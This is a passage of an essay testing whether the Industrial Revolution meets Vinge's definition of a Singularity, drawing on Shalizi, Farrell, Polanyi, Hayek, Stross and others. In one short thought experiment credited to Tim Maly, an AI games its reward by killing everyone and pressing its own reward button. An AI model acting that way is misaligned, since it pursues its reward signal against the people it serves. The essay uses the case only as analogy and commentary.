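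The fifth check is the creation of vast, inhuman systems that process information, communicate and control, by which Shalizi means the self-regulating market (an economy in which prices alone govern land, labour and money) and modern bureaucracies, public or private. He borrows Nietzsche's description of the state, "the coldest of all cold monsters", and says these systems treat people like straw dogs, ritual objects that worshippers in ancient China honoured and then threw away. State statistics show how quickly bureaucracy grew. In the 1780s British writers still disagreed about whether the country's population was rising or falling. Britain held its first census in 1801, and in 1890 the United States used Herman Hollerith's electric punched-card machines to count nearly 63 million people.

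The last item is these systems' implacable drive to bring more and more of the world inside themselves. According to the historian Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and over 84% in 1914, counting former colonies such as the United States. This item and the one about straw dogs both relate to Vinge's fifth condition, the loss of human control.

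Only the fifth check comes close to the first condition, that a superhuman intelligence causes the change. In it, Shalizi apologises for the word "drive", which is the best he can do, and rejects "agenda" and "purpose" as too anthropomorphic. The systems, he writes, "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". He doesn't claim superhuman intelligence in any of the six checks, and he comes close to denying it. By Vinge's definition, then, the Industrial Revolution was not a Singularity. The phrase "as we experience intelligence" leaves room to argue that a market thinks in its own way, but Shalizi doesn't argue this.

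### Was he joking?

He was partly joking. He introduces the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion" and files it under "Modest Proposals", after Jonathan Swift's satire recommending that the poor sell their children as food. He says he had nursed it for years and posted it because he had no new thoughts and *The Half-Made World* had reminded him of it. In that fantasy novel by Felix Gilman, railway engines with minds of their own rule an industrial empire.

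The post ends by asking why science fiction writers keep placing "a pale mirage" of the Singularity in our future if it is so plainly visible in our past. Shalizi's tentative answer uses Hegel's line that the owl of Minerva flies at dusk, meaning that people come to understand an age only as it ends. He suggests that it is late afternoon, and we are dreaming of the half-glimpsed events of the day. After Vinge's death, Henry Farrell, a political scientist who has often written with Shalizi, took the same view in earnest. His *Vico's Singularity* (2024) calls today's debates about the Singularity footnotes to the perplexity that the Industrial Revolution caused.

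This argument works better as a point about science fiction than as a way to classify the Industrial Revolution, because the point about fiction needs only a strong resemblance between the imagined event and the real one, which the six checks show. But the resemblance may also exist because writers expect an upheaval, given that one has happened before and they think there could be another. In that case, the nineteenth century counts in favour of a future Singularity, because it shows that something of the kind can happen.

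Shalizi may be joking in tone, but he means the history. He filed the post under "The Great Transformation", the title of Karl Polanyi's book on the rise of the market economy, and readers took it seriously. The economist J. W. Mason had already drafted a post with the same thesis but couldn't get it to work. In *The Singularity Is Over*, Mason says that Shalizi gets it exactly right and suggests only one change, replacing "self-regulating market system" with "Capital". This is a bigger change than it looks, because capital needs owners who invest for profit, and it can grow through monopolies and state contracts as well as through free markets. Mason keeps the bureaucracies in Shalizi's account, as he has to, because capitalists didn't run the census.

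Mason adds that the previous half-century had seen slower technological innovation, "by any reasonable metric", than any other fifty years since the end of the eighteenth century. He doesn't say which metric, and he was writing before the present wave of AI. Still, if change has slowed since Shalizi's end date, as Mason's claim suggests, it makes sense to speak of the great transition as finished.

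The literary scholar Alan Jacobs thought the post was beautifully put but was less convinced. In a reply on the site of The New Atlantis, he argued that a Singularity that can happen without our noticing, or that people can debate afterwards, isn't the one its worshippers hope for. "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all," he wrote, using the Christian theological term for the end of the world. The only reader to comment below his reply made a simpler objection, quoting Vinge's sentence that superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity.

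Vinge's writing gives Jacobs some support. Vinge expected the approaching Singularity to loom over human affairs until the idea was commonplace, and nobody in 1760 talked of a coming industrial age in that way. But people did notice industrialisation once it was under way, and the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machinery from 1811, noticed it very early. The general name came later. "Industrial revolution" became a standard term in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in 1884, about a century after the event began. This delay roughly fits Hegel's image of the owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk, meaning that people understand an era only as it ends. Jacobs is right that this can't satisfy anyone hoping for the end of the world. However, Vinge's definition doesn't require the survivors to agree on what happened, and one of the outcomes he listed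 in 1998 was a Singularity that nobody could recognise.

The idea also reached the study of international relations. In *Singularity or Aberration*, Musgrave and Nexon (2013) responded to Barry Buzan and George Lawson, who had urged the field to learn more from the nineteenth century. They argued that the century may have less to teach about the present than Buzan and Lawson thought. It might have been a Singularity, in which industrial take-off permanently changed how politics, culture and economics relate to one another, or an aberration, during which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the world's usual centres of power. The second possibility is a useful check on Shalizi's sixth item. European rule over most of the world's land looked like an implacable drive in 1914, but most of the colonies were independent sixty years later, although factories and government statistics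 remained.

### Over by 1918, or still going on?

Shalizi gives no reason for choosing 1918. The obvious one is that the First World War ended that year, and with it the political order of the long nineteenth century. But if his six checks fit the century before 1918, they also fit the century after it. Most of the world's people still worked on the land in 1918, and a commenter on Mason's post pointed out that many countries, including China, were still industrialising. Computers and antibiotics were yet to come.

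Farrell (2025) drops the end date in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a lecture he gave in Naples. He quotes most of the 2010 post and proposes that we are somewhere in the middle of a very long transformation, which he calls a "Slow Singularity". In his account, mechanised factories, electricity, the computer and AI are successive rounds of it. Each round takes a long time because people have to reorganise their work and politics, and they fight over who will benefit.

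Shalizi's 2010 post described the Singularity as over, but he has since changed his view. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, May 2026) says that the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, citing that post, and treats AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution".

The new date fits the evidence better, but it has drawbacks. A Singularity that ended in 1918 has a before and an after, and Shalizi could say that we live after it. If it is still going on after two hundred years, it has lasted longer than even the slow takeoff Vinge allowed for, and it is hard to distinguish from modern history in general. The claim is also hard to refute, because any new technology can count as the next round. By the 2010 date, AI arrived almost a century after the Singularity ended. The 2026 date makes AI part of the Singularity, but as one of several social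 technologies (systematic ways of organising relations among people, like markets or bureaucracies), and not as the superhuman mind Vinge expected.

### Would farming or printing pass?

A checklist for the Singularity is only useful if some things fail it. Farming, which began in the Middle East more than 11,000 years ago, and European printing, which began in the 1450s, are good test cases because both changed human life enormously, but hardly anyone calls either the Singularity.

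| Shalizi's check | Farming | Printing |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, unpredictable technology | Unpredictable, but very slow | Books multiplied fast; the hand press changed little before 1800 |
| Transformation of ecology, mentality and society | Yes | Yes, apart from ecology |
| Space and time annihilated | No; farmers were more tied to one place | In part |
| Fusion with machines | No | No |
| Vast, inhuman systems | Yes, but thousands of years later | Hardly |
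| Drive to expand | Yes | Yes; more than 200 towns had presses by 1500 |

Farming does uncomfortably well on these checks. The systems it led to were the first states, whose officials were recording barley rations on clay tablets in Mesopotamia by about 3200 BCE. Even its failure on the fourth check, the fusion of human beings with their technology, is debatable. Dairying gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults, and the genes for it spread through whole populations, which is a deeper fusion than anything that happened in a cotton mill.

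The best reply is that only industrialisation meets all six criteria, and that it did so within about a century. This is true, and it easily rules out printing. But it rules out farming only on speed, and the checklist sets no threshold for speed, the size of the transformation or the vastness of the system. Shalizi could add thresholds, but he would be choosing them with knowledge of the nineteenth century, so it would be no surprise if the nineteenth century met them. He could instead count farming as a Singularity, as Hanson does because it began a new growth mode. The Industrial Revolution would then be *a* Singularity but not *the* Singularity, which is a more modest claim than Shalizi made in 2010.

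### Did people keep control?

Masoud Makrehchi, a computer engineer at Ontario Tech University, thinks nothing in history qualifies as a Singularity. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists seven candidates, from the invention of writing to the Internet, and calls them phase transitions, meaning rapid shifts that people could still govern. In each case, new norms and institutions eventually absorbed the shock. He writes that the Industrial Revolution broke earlier limits on growth, but that it came in waves, and that politics and scarce resources constrained it. He points to the period's reforms of labour law and market regulation.

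Those reforms were real but slow. Parliament first limited the hours of pauper apprentices in cotton mills in 1802, but provided no professional inspectors to enforce the limit. In 1833 it created four inspectors for the whole country. Women and young people in textile mills got a ten-hour day in 1847. One of Makrehchi's proposed tests for AI is whether labour markets, education and law adapt within years, which would mean continuity, or are overwhelmed within months, which would mean a real break. The 45 years between the first limit and the ten-hour day fit neither outcome very well.

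His rule also depends heavily on the word "eventually". Institutions will eventually catch up with any transition that leaves people alive and organised enough to build them, and historians can study only transitions of that kind. The rule could therefore hold for every case in the record and still be little help in predicting whether the next one will be governable. His section on the Industrial Revolution mostly draws parallels with AI and doesn't show who was governing what.

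Polanyi tells the same story in much more detail and with a worse ending. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argues that a self-regulating market has to treat labour, land and money as goods for sale, although nobody produces them for that purpose. Labour is what people do with their lives, and land is the natural world they live in. If both are left to the price mechanism, the market will destroy the society it depends on. So people of every class pushed back, with factory laws, trade unions, tariffs and central banks. Polanyi calls the spread of the market and the resistance to it a "double movement". He wrote that "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," meaning that politicians had built the free market deliberately, while the resistance was spontaneous. One of his examples is the Poor Law of 1834, which pushed the English poor into a national labour market by restricting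 relief outside the workhouse.

Up to this point Polanyi supports Makrehchi, since society did protect itself. But Polanyi argues that this protection also kept wages and prices from moving as freely as the international gold standard required. In his account, the strain built up until the system collapsed in the 1930s, with fascism as one of the results. Institutions had caught up with the market, yet they helped cause a catastrophe that nobody had chosen. One can dispute how much of fascism this explains, but his account still shows that a society can adapt without being in control.

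Setting Makrehchi against Shalizi raises a further difficulty. The factory inspectors, central banks and statistical offices that governed the market were bureaucracies, and bureaucracies are the other half of Shalizi's fifth check. Shalizi therefore treats as evidence of lost control the same institutions that Makrehchi treats as evidence of control. Farrell takes a position between them, saying that we don't fully understand these systems but try to moderate them, and set one against another to make room to live in. The ten-hour day seems to support him, since mill workers and their allies campaigned for it for years and got a bureaucracy to enforce it against the mills.

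The people with that much influence lived mostly in the industrial countries. Polanyi noted how peaceful the great powers were with one another in Europe between 1815 and 1914. Elsewhere, they were conquering much of the world with industrial weapons. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian force with machine guns and river gunboats killed more than 10,000 men in a morning and lost fewer than fifty. A transition that had started on another continent had put the future of the Sudanese in the hands of a power they could neither match nor bargain with. Vinge feared something similar for humanity as a whole, except that in Sudan the power was other human beings.

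In the First World War the great powers used the same industrial capacity against one another, and around nine million soldiers died. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables helped cause the war, because once one army began to mobilise, the others could not safely wait. If he was right, this is the best example of the people in charge losing control of an industrial system. Many historians reject his argument and argue that ministers in Vienna and Berlin wanted a war or knowingly risked one.

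A better test of control is whether anyone could refuse industrialization. Japan's rulers had shut out most foreigners for two centuries when Americans arrived in steam warships in 1853 and demanded that they open the country. Fifteen years later the government had fallen, and its successors began building railways, factories and a conscript army so that Japan wouldn't end up like China, which Britain had forced open in the First Opium War. Vinge's argument against bans on superhuman machines lacked a historical case, and Japan is a fairly good one. Moravec wrote that Metaman was "essentially unstoppable", though individual choices influenced the details of its growth. In the nineteenth century those details included the length of the working day and which peoples lived under foreign rule, so people still had a great deal to fight over. But no country that steamships could reach kept the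 industrial world out for long.

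## Could people have foreseen or understood industrial society?

Japan's first railway opened in 1872, more than forty years after Britain's, so Japanese officials could visit Britain to see what an industrial country looked like. The British had no earlier example to study. Vinge's condition that prior understanding fails could mean that people failed to predict industrial society, that they could not have predicted it from what they knew, or that they could not have understood it even if somebody had explained it to them. The first does not imply the third, since people often fail to predict elections that they are able to understand. Vinge's flatworm at the opera illustrates the third, because no explanation would help the flatworm understand the performance.

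### The hopes of the 1790s

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, spent the winter of 1793 hiding from the revolutionary government and writing a history of human progress. In its last chapter, *Future Progress of Man*, he argued that because scientists predict by assuming that the laws of nature stay constant, a philosopher may try to predict human history on the same assumption. He expected machines and looms to make better goods with less labour, and less land to feed more people. Families would pool their savings to insure themselves against old age and early death, with mathematicians calculating the odds. He also expected women to gain equal rights, colonial monopolies to fall, and nations to regard war as the worst of crimes.

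Condorcet's economic predictions were startlingly accurate. Germany made old-age insurance compulsory for most workers in 1889, and farmers in rich countries now feed far more people from each acre. His political predictions were much less accurate, except on women's rights. He thought Europeans would become Africa's benefactors, but they spent the next century conquering it. He made both sets of predictions by extending what he took to be the direction of enlightened opinion, so a reader in 1800 could not have known which to believe.

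The English philosopher William Godwin made bolder predictions in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). Steam engines and weaving engines already saved a great deal of labour, and he saw no limit to such improvement. He thought a plough might one day work a field with nobody watching it, as driverless tractors now can. He also argued that because mind has some power over matter and keeps progressing, its power would extend "beyond any bounds we are able to prescribe to it". Eventually, he thought, people would need neither sleep nor sex, and would not die. The critic Anthony Galluzzo, in *The Singularity in the 1790s*, calls this a 1790s version of the technological Singularity. Godwin's argument has the same gap as Good's, since each gain might be smaller than the last.

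These were a new kind of forecast. Earlier utopias never changed, as Morton observed in *The English Utopia* (1952), but in Godwin's day writers began to imagine progress continuing inside utopia. The clergyman Thomas Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) to answer Godwin and Condorcet. He said the question of the day was whether man would now "start forwards with accelerated velocity towards illimitable, and hitherto unconceived improvement" or swing forever between happiness and misery.

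Malthus thought that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, while the food supply could at best grow by the same fixed amount in each such period. Starting with seven million people in Britain, he calculated that unchecked growth would produce 112 million in a century, with food for only 35 million. He expected hunger, disease and delayed marriage to prevent this by keeping the population down to what the land could feed.

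Malthus's argument seems to fit the growth of Great Britain's population, which reached 37 million in 1901, but not how those people lived. They ate better than their ancestors had in 1798, and much of their bread was made from North American wheat carried by railway and steamship. His starting figure for the population was also too low, since the census of 1801 counted about ten and a half million people. Condorcet had already considered the objection that population might outrun food. He thought the danger was very far off and that by then people would choose to have fewer children. Western Europeans began to do so on a large scale within about a century.

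### Why the economists expected growth to stop

The three great economists of the period, Adam Smith, Malthus and David Ricardo, all dismissed the possibility of what later generations called the industrial revolution, as the historian E. A. Wrigley points out in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010). They had a good argument. Production takes labour, capital and land, and only the supply of land is fixed. Nearly everything then came from the land, including wool, leather, timber and the charcoal that ironmasters burned in their furnaces. A growing economy would have to find more land for food, sheep and fuel on the same island.

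Farmers would have to move on to worse soil or work the good soil harder, and either way each extra worker would add less than the one before. Ricardo concluded that wages would take a growing share of what farmers had left after paying rent, so profits would fall until nobody had much reason to invest. He thought the result would be permanent because of "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

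The economists could also point to Holland. Smith thought it richer than England for its size, and noticed that its government could borrow at 2% when England's paid 3%. He took the low rate as a sign that the Dutch were running out of good investments. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, finds that England was following the Dutch, about a century behind. Roughly 40% of Dutch workers were in agriculture in the 1670s, and England reached about the same share by 1800. Dutch growth had stalled by Smith's time, and he saw no reason why English growth would not stall too.

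Growth did not stall, because the English were burning coal, the remains of plants that grew some 300 million years ago. Wrigley quotes a rule of thumb that each ton of coal burned in a year frees a hectare of land otherwise needed for firewood. Early in the nineteenth century, British mines produced more than 20 million tons a year. Great Britain covers about 23 million hectares, so at that rate coal supplied as much fuel as a forest nearly as large as the island. Wrigley calls the economists' forecasts logical but unfounded, and says the English found their escape "by happenstance rather than conscious design".

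Some scholars think this understates how much the economists saw. *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* points out that they lived among the changes and could hardly help being impressed by them. They may also have thought the end of growth was so distant that it mattered mainly as a theoretical device. Ricardo certainly believed that importing grain could delay it. But economists can be impressed by growth and still expect it to end, and none of the three described a country in which ordinary people would grow steadily richer for two hundred years.

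### Marx, Engels and Jevons

By the 1840s observers could see that output was rising fast and would probably go on rising. In a VoxEU article, Wrigley says that Karl Marx's generation was the first to grasp this fully. Marx and Friedrich Engels thought the growth had taken everybody by surprise. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) they asked what earlier century had "even a presentiment that such productive forces slumbered in the lap of social labour".

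In 1848, Marx and Engels correctly predicted that industry would spread across the world and force other countries to copy it. They also predicted that workers would sink deeper into poverty as industry advanced and then overthrow their employers, but real wages in Britain rose substantially over the next half-century. A Marxist revolution first succeeded in 1917, in Russia, where most people were still peasants. Engels had gone further in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), predicting an imminent revolution in England. He kept the prediction when he republished the book in English in 1892, and blamed it on his "youthful ardour".

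The economist William Stanley Jevons understood the importance of coal, which Smith and Ricardo had largely missed, and he too forecast an end to growth. In *The Coal Question* (1865) he wrote that "our present happy progressive condition is a thing of limited duration." He estimated that British coal consumption was growing by 3.5% a year. If that continued, the country would need about 467 million tons in 1911 and 2,600 million in 1961, which was impossible. Miners would have to dig deeper, coal would become more expensive, and industry would move to places where it was cheap, above all the United States.

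Much of what Jevons predicted came true. British coal output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913, and by then the United States had long since overtaken Britain. But Jevons had considered petroleum as a substitute and dismissed it as scarcer and less certain than coal. A century after his book appeared, the British were mining less coal than in 1913 and were about three times as rich as when he wrote. Jevons had identified the fuel behind the transformation and had good figures for it, but he still misjudged what would follow.

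### Could they have known better?

These forecasts show that nobody got industrial society right as a whole, although several people got large parts of it right. Whether anyone could have done better depends on when they were writing.

Smith had some of the evidence close at hand. He taught at Glasgow while James Watt kept a workshop in the university, and Watt's improved steam engine first entered commercial use in March 1776, the month *The Wealth of Nations* appeared. Smith also noted that British manufacturers tended to settle near coalfields. According to the estimates in VoxEU, coal already supplied about 61% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1750s, counting the food that people and draught animals ate. But Smith had no such figures, which historians compiled in recent decades. Coal was also mostly a source of heat in his day. The Dutch had cheap heat from peat, and it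 had not kept their economy growing, so someone reasoning carefully in 1776 would probably have agreed with Smith.

A Times Higher Education reviewer, in *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, objects that coal can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why people in England kept responding to opportunities by inventing things. If so, Condorcet, who had counted on the growth of knowledge, was closer to the truth than Ricardo. Yet in 1793 he had no way to show that new knowledge would outpace diminishing returns on land, which it had never done for long.

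By 1830 a good forecast was possible. In January of that year, eight months before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, the historian Thomas Macaulay predicted in the *Edinburgh Review* that by 1930 Britain and Ireland would have fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own time, with machines "constructed on principles yet undiscovered" in every house. He wrote that readers would think him insane for predicting this. In 1931 Britain and Ireland had about 49 million people, and many of their houses had electric light, powered by generators that used a principle Michael Faraday discovered in 1831.

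Macaulay also expected farms on the summit of Ben Nevis and no travel except by steam. He assumed that past improvement would continue, an assumption that would have badly misled a Dutchman in 1670. Still, he got the outline right while the transition was still under way, without a greater intelligence to explain it to him. People in 1776 had mostly lacked information, some of which arrived within two generations.

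### Explaining a railway to someone from 1700

Suppose somebody had travelled back to London in 1700 and tried to describe the next two centuries. An educated listener would already have known most of the parts of a railway. Horses were pulling coal wagons along wooden rails near Newcastle, and in 1698 Thomas Savery had patented an engine that raised water "by the impellent force of fire". The visitor would have to explain how steam can turn a wheel, but could do so in an afternoon. A joint-stock company would need less explanation, because England had more than a hundred of them by 1695 and Londoners traded their shares in coffee houses.

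Electromagnetism would be harder to understand, but most people today don't understand it either. Newton and Leibniz were alive in 1700 and could have learned the mathematics. Condorcet thought people could always keep up with new knowledge because, as facts multiply, people sort them under more general laws and find simpler ways to express them. He thought ordinary minds could then grasp truths that had once taken the best minds their utmost effort. Schoolchildren now do calculus that few people in Europe could follow in 1700.

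Some people raised in a pre-industrial country learned to understand industrial society without any change to their brains. In 1863 five young men from western Japan broke the law against foreign travel and sailed for England, where they studied at University College London. They had some European science from Dutch books, but they had grown up in a country with no railways and almost no factories. One of them, Inoue Masaru, came home to run the government's railways, and by 1880 Japanese engineers had built a line through the hills east of Kyoto without foreign engineers. Another, Itō Hirobumi, became Japan's first prime minister.

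Vinge was thinking of a gap in understanding that teaching cannot close. He compared it to the gap between a human and a chimpanzee or, as he added with a smiley to Finney and colleagues, a goldfish. Nobody could explain a joint-stock company to a chimpanzee, because chimpanzees lack the capacity to understand one. Industrialisation never produced such a gap among human beings.

A reader who commented on Henry Farrell's essay *Vico's Singularity*, on the newsletter Programmable Mutter, suggests that someone who lived before modern institutions such as the asylum and the prison would struggle in a fundamental way to grasp what a modern person thinks and feels, and that a modern person would have the same trouble understanding them. He draws on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who argued that these institutions changed how people understand themselves. The diary of Samuel Pepys is evidence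 against the second half of this claim, because modern readers can, with the help of footnotes, understand what he wrote in the 1660s about his career, his eyesight, his quarrels with his wife and his fear of the plague.

### The receding horizon

Michael Lorrey's idea of a horizon that recedes as people advance fits the industrial case rather well. A Londoner of 1700 could not foresee the world of 1900, but Macaulay, living later, could foresee that of 1930. Lorrey thought that groups at different levels would keep living side by side, incomprehensible to one another, in an extreme generation gap. But he expected people's intelligence to grow as they advanced, whereas the Victorians needed only schools and books to advance.

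Vinge disliked the word "horizon", but he conceded to Lorrey that anyone who became greater than human would see the change as one, and that the word rightly implied that change would continue. He didn't name the Industrial Revolution as one of the earlier horizons to which human minds had adjusted, but it is hard to think of a better example.

Hal Finney doubted that even a gap as wide as Vinge's would make prediction impossible. He was answering the common claim that a superhuman mind will be to us as we are to insects, so we can know nothing about it. Finney replied that insects don't understand anything in our sense, so the comparison has to be about something they do have, a working model of the world built into their behaviour. By that measure, they cope with us fairly well. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have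 done well out of human society without predicting much about it.

Finney concluded only that we might foresee some simple things about superhuman minds, which seems right. But fleas adapted to living with humans through natural selection over many generations. Moths have not had time to adapt to electric lamps, so their instincts fail around them. People meeting a superhuman mind for the first time would be more like the moths. Finney's argument also makes Vinge's condition a matter of degree. Someone in 1700 could have predicted that Londoners in 1900 would eat bread, marry and pay rent, so we have to ask which predictions fail and whether people needed them.

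In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay from his online book The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that the difficulty lies in understanding the present rather than the future, because people cannot perceive a real change of level while they are going through it. He imagines a caveman trying to convince his friends that they are talking, but they miss the point and ask whether he has finished with a bone. The essay also makes a more familiar point about exponential curves, which Kelly says would have looked just as steep to Benjamin Franklin in 1800 (Franklin died in 1790).

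Kelly compares a transition of this kind to neurons that gradually make up a mind none of them can see. The early Industrial Revolution fits that comparison. Wrigley writes that a man in the street in the 1790s would have known all about the revolution in France, and would have been astonished to hear that he was living through a more important one at home. The comparison fits later decades less well. Thomas Carlyle was calling his own time the "Age of Machinery" by 1829, with most of the change still to come, and the Victorians saw a great deal of the transition they were part of.

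Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered Kelly by lowering the standard. He said the metaphor refers to an event horizon, which is difficult but not impossible to see past. If difficulty is enough, Britain in 1776 meets the standard, but so does almost any period followed by a surprising century.

### Systems that nobody grasps

Farrell makes a different case for a failure of understanding, which doesn't depend on what anybody in 1700 could have foreseen. He starts with Giambattista Vico, an eighteenth-century philosopher in Naples, who held that people can fully understand only what they have made, and so should be able to understand history, because they make it. Farrell contrasts this with Franz Kafka's novels, in which the hero struggles with institutions too large and irrational for him to understand. In Programmable Mutter, Farrell sides mostly with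 Kafka. People have lived for centuries among vast systems they built together, such as markets, bureaucracies and democracies, and he doesn't think they will ever fully understand them.

When Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, after the banks had collapsed, she asked why nobody had seen the crisis coming. The people who failed to see it had grown up inside the economic system, and many of them ran it.

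Damien Sullivan told Finney and colleagues in 1998 that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. But somebody at Boeing or one of its suppliers understands each part, and engineers have drawings that show how the parts fit together. A market is harder to understand because no such drawings exist for it. Even if each trader knows his own business well, together they can produce a crash that none of them expected or wanted.

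But the English of 1700 didn't understand their own economy either, so this failure doesn't distinguish industrial society from what came before. In 1720, investors from dukes to servants, including Newton, lost fortunes in South Sea Company shares. Industrialisation brought a serious change by making economic systems much larger and tying more people's lives to them, but a modern financial crisis would baffle an economist in much the same way as a visitor from 1700. Vinge, by contrast, expected humans to be baffled because something far more intelligent would be doing the thinking.

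The Industrial Revolution therefore meets only the weaker forms of Vinge's condition. Hardly anyone predicted industrial society before it was well under way, and in 1776 the best available reasoning strongly supported the wrong prediction. By 1830, a clever journalist could sketch the next hundred years. People who had a chance to study industrial society could always understand it, as five students from Japan did in London.

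## Are markets and corporations superhuman intelligences?

The students from Japan could learn how a railway company worked because people like them had built it and ran it. But Vinge allowed for a superhuman mind with people as its parts. His 1993 essay includes, as one route to such a mind, the possibility that large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. He also suggested regarding a team with good enough software as a "combination organism". If people can form a mind in this way, perhaps a market or a company is one already. Capitalism would then have the superhuman cause that Shalizi's six checks did not establish.

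The argument usually conflates the claims that markets and firms are more intelligent than any person, that they have their own goals, and that people cannot control them. One can be true without the others. A chess program can play brilliantly while following its owner's instructions, and a forest fire can escape control without having goals. Vinge's definition depends on the first claim. He expected a loss of control but did not require it, so evidence that companies are greedy or hard to restrain does not show that they are a Singularity.

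### What a price can do

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning and explained how a market uses information. A planner would need to know which machine is idle and which ship is leaving half empty. But millions of people each know a few such facts, and many of the facts change before anyone could report them. Hayek wanted to know how an economy can use knowledge that no one person has in full.

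Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. Buyers now want more tin than is available at the old price, so the few who know why bid the price up. A canning company on another continent sees only that tin costs more. It makes the coating on its cans thinner and puts some of its fruit in glass jars. The extra demand for jars raises the price of glass, so other users of glass start to economise. Meanwhile, the owner of a poor mine finds that it now pays to reopen it. Before long, tens of thousands of people are using tin more sparingly. Nobody has ordered them to, and hardly any of them know whether a mine closed or a new use appeared. Hayek thought it very significant that they don't need to know.

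Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe a price as a simple, usable summary of a vast amount of detail. Buyers and sellers of tin, for example, together solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, so it can seem that the market is thinking.

The later history of tin is a reason to doubt that markets are intelligent. The International Tin Council, a body of governments from producing and consuming countries, held the price up for years by buying the metal. Packaging firms moved to aluminium, and Brazil, which had not joined the council, mined far more tin than before. They were responding to the price just as Hayek described, except that tin was not scarce. In October 1985 the council ran out of money, and within months the price had fallen by more than half. Individual traders had suspected for some time that this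 would happen, but the price system had transmitted false information as efficiently as true information. Hayek himself compared it to a system of telecommunications, which carries messages without understanding them.

### Firms that build what nobody can grasp

Damien Sullivan made the case for the intelligence of markets and corporations in *Singularity: been there, done that*, his contribution of 13 September 1998 to the debate among Finney and colleagues. He drew on Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which civilisations in a region called the High Beyond make devices that people lower down cannot make, even when they understand them, because physics in the High Beyond permits more complex organisation. Sullivan thought that Western countries and Japan had a similar advantage. Their people were much like people elsewhere, but literacy, reliable contracts and a working price system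 let them form companies that could finish projects "exceeding anyone's grasp". When a project ended, the company could dissolve and its members recombine in others, as they constantly did in Silicon Valley.

Sullivan did not think such a company had a superhuman consciousness. A human chief executive still makes the decisions, but bases them on a superhuman amount of work by others, and the consequences are too complex for any one person to follow. He concluded that joining brains directly would be revolutionary for individuals but would change little above the level of the individual, because Western economies already use the same type of process.

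Two of Sullivan's largest examples of the "Great Market" at work, the American war economy of the 1940s and the moon landing, were projects that a government ordered and paid for. They are better evidence for the power of organisation in general than for capitalism. A third example was Iridium, a satellite telephone network that Motorola and its partners were then completing. Its 66 satellites worked and could connect a caller almost anywhere on Earth. The service opened that November and went bankrupt the following August, after the partners had spent about $5 billion, because the handsets were bulky and cost around $3,000, and most of the business travellers who were supposed to buy them already had mobile phones. The organisation was far better than any individual at building the network, but it judged whether people would want it no better than a sensible individual could have.

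*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* is another defence of this view. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation and points out that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences. It also reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, that organisations are not as versatile as human beings. Versatility matters because Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity. A company can become more versatile by hiring a novelist, but the novel it gets will be about as good as that novelist can write, so hiring does not make the company better than every human at writing novels.

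### From profit-seeking to artificial intelligence

Later writers paid more attention to goals. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013), a blog post by Tim Maly, begins with a thought experiment about an AI whose makers press a button whenever it gets an answer right. The presses are meant to stand for helping people. Once the AI is powerful enough, it kills everyone and has the button pressed automatically, because that yields more presses.

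Maly thinks profit has worked the same way. For a long time, a company could usually make money only by selling people something that improved their lives, so pursuing profit was close to pursuing human welfare, though not identical. Then the two separated because companies had become strong enough to reshape politics and the planet to suit themselves. He asks whether capitalism has "gone feral". He also says that he wrote the post hastily, and that racism, sexism and colonialism make it hard to defend any claim that profit-seeking used to benefit people. That last point is a large concession, since it removes the tame period that "gone feral" implies. Sugar planters in eighteenth-century Jamaica, for example, maximised profit by using slave labour.

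The novelist Charles Stross gave a longer version at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when a British law let anybody register a company for a fee. A corporation is artificial, the law treats it as a person, and it replaces its employees much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever its stated purpose, it needs revenue to survive, as a mammal needs to breathe. Stross therefore likens every company to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the solar system into paperclips because it has no other goal.

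His best example is the car industry. Together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, it has changed the layout of cities and the law on crossing the street, and road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year. He does not think the industry is beyond control. Regulators made manufacturers fit seat belts and crumple zones, and in the United States deaths per mile driven fell by nearly 80% between the mid-1960s and the year he spoke. But regulators are often too close to the industry they oversee, and they often act late. Uber had been operating for eight years before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service.

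Stross does not offer this as evidence that the Singularity has happened. In the same talk, he says he is giving up on the Singularity as an explanation of anything, and he compares today's software to a Boeing 737, which flies without being much like a seagull. He uses "AI" for a system that pursues a goal regardless of what people want, and he says little about whether such a system is clever.

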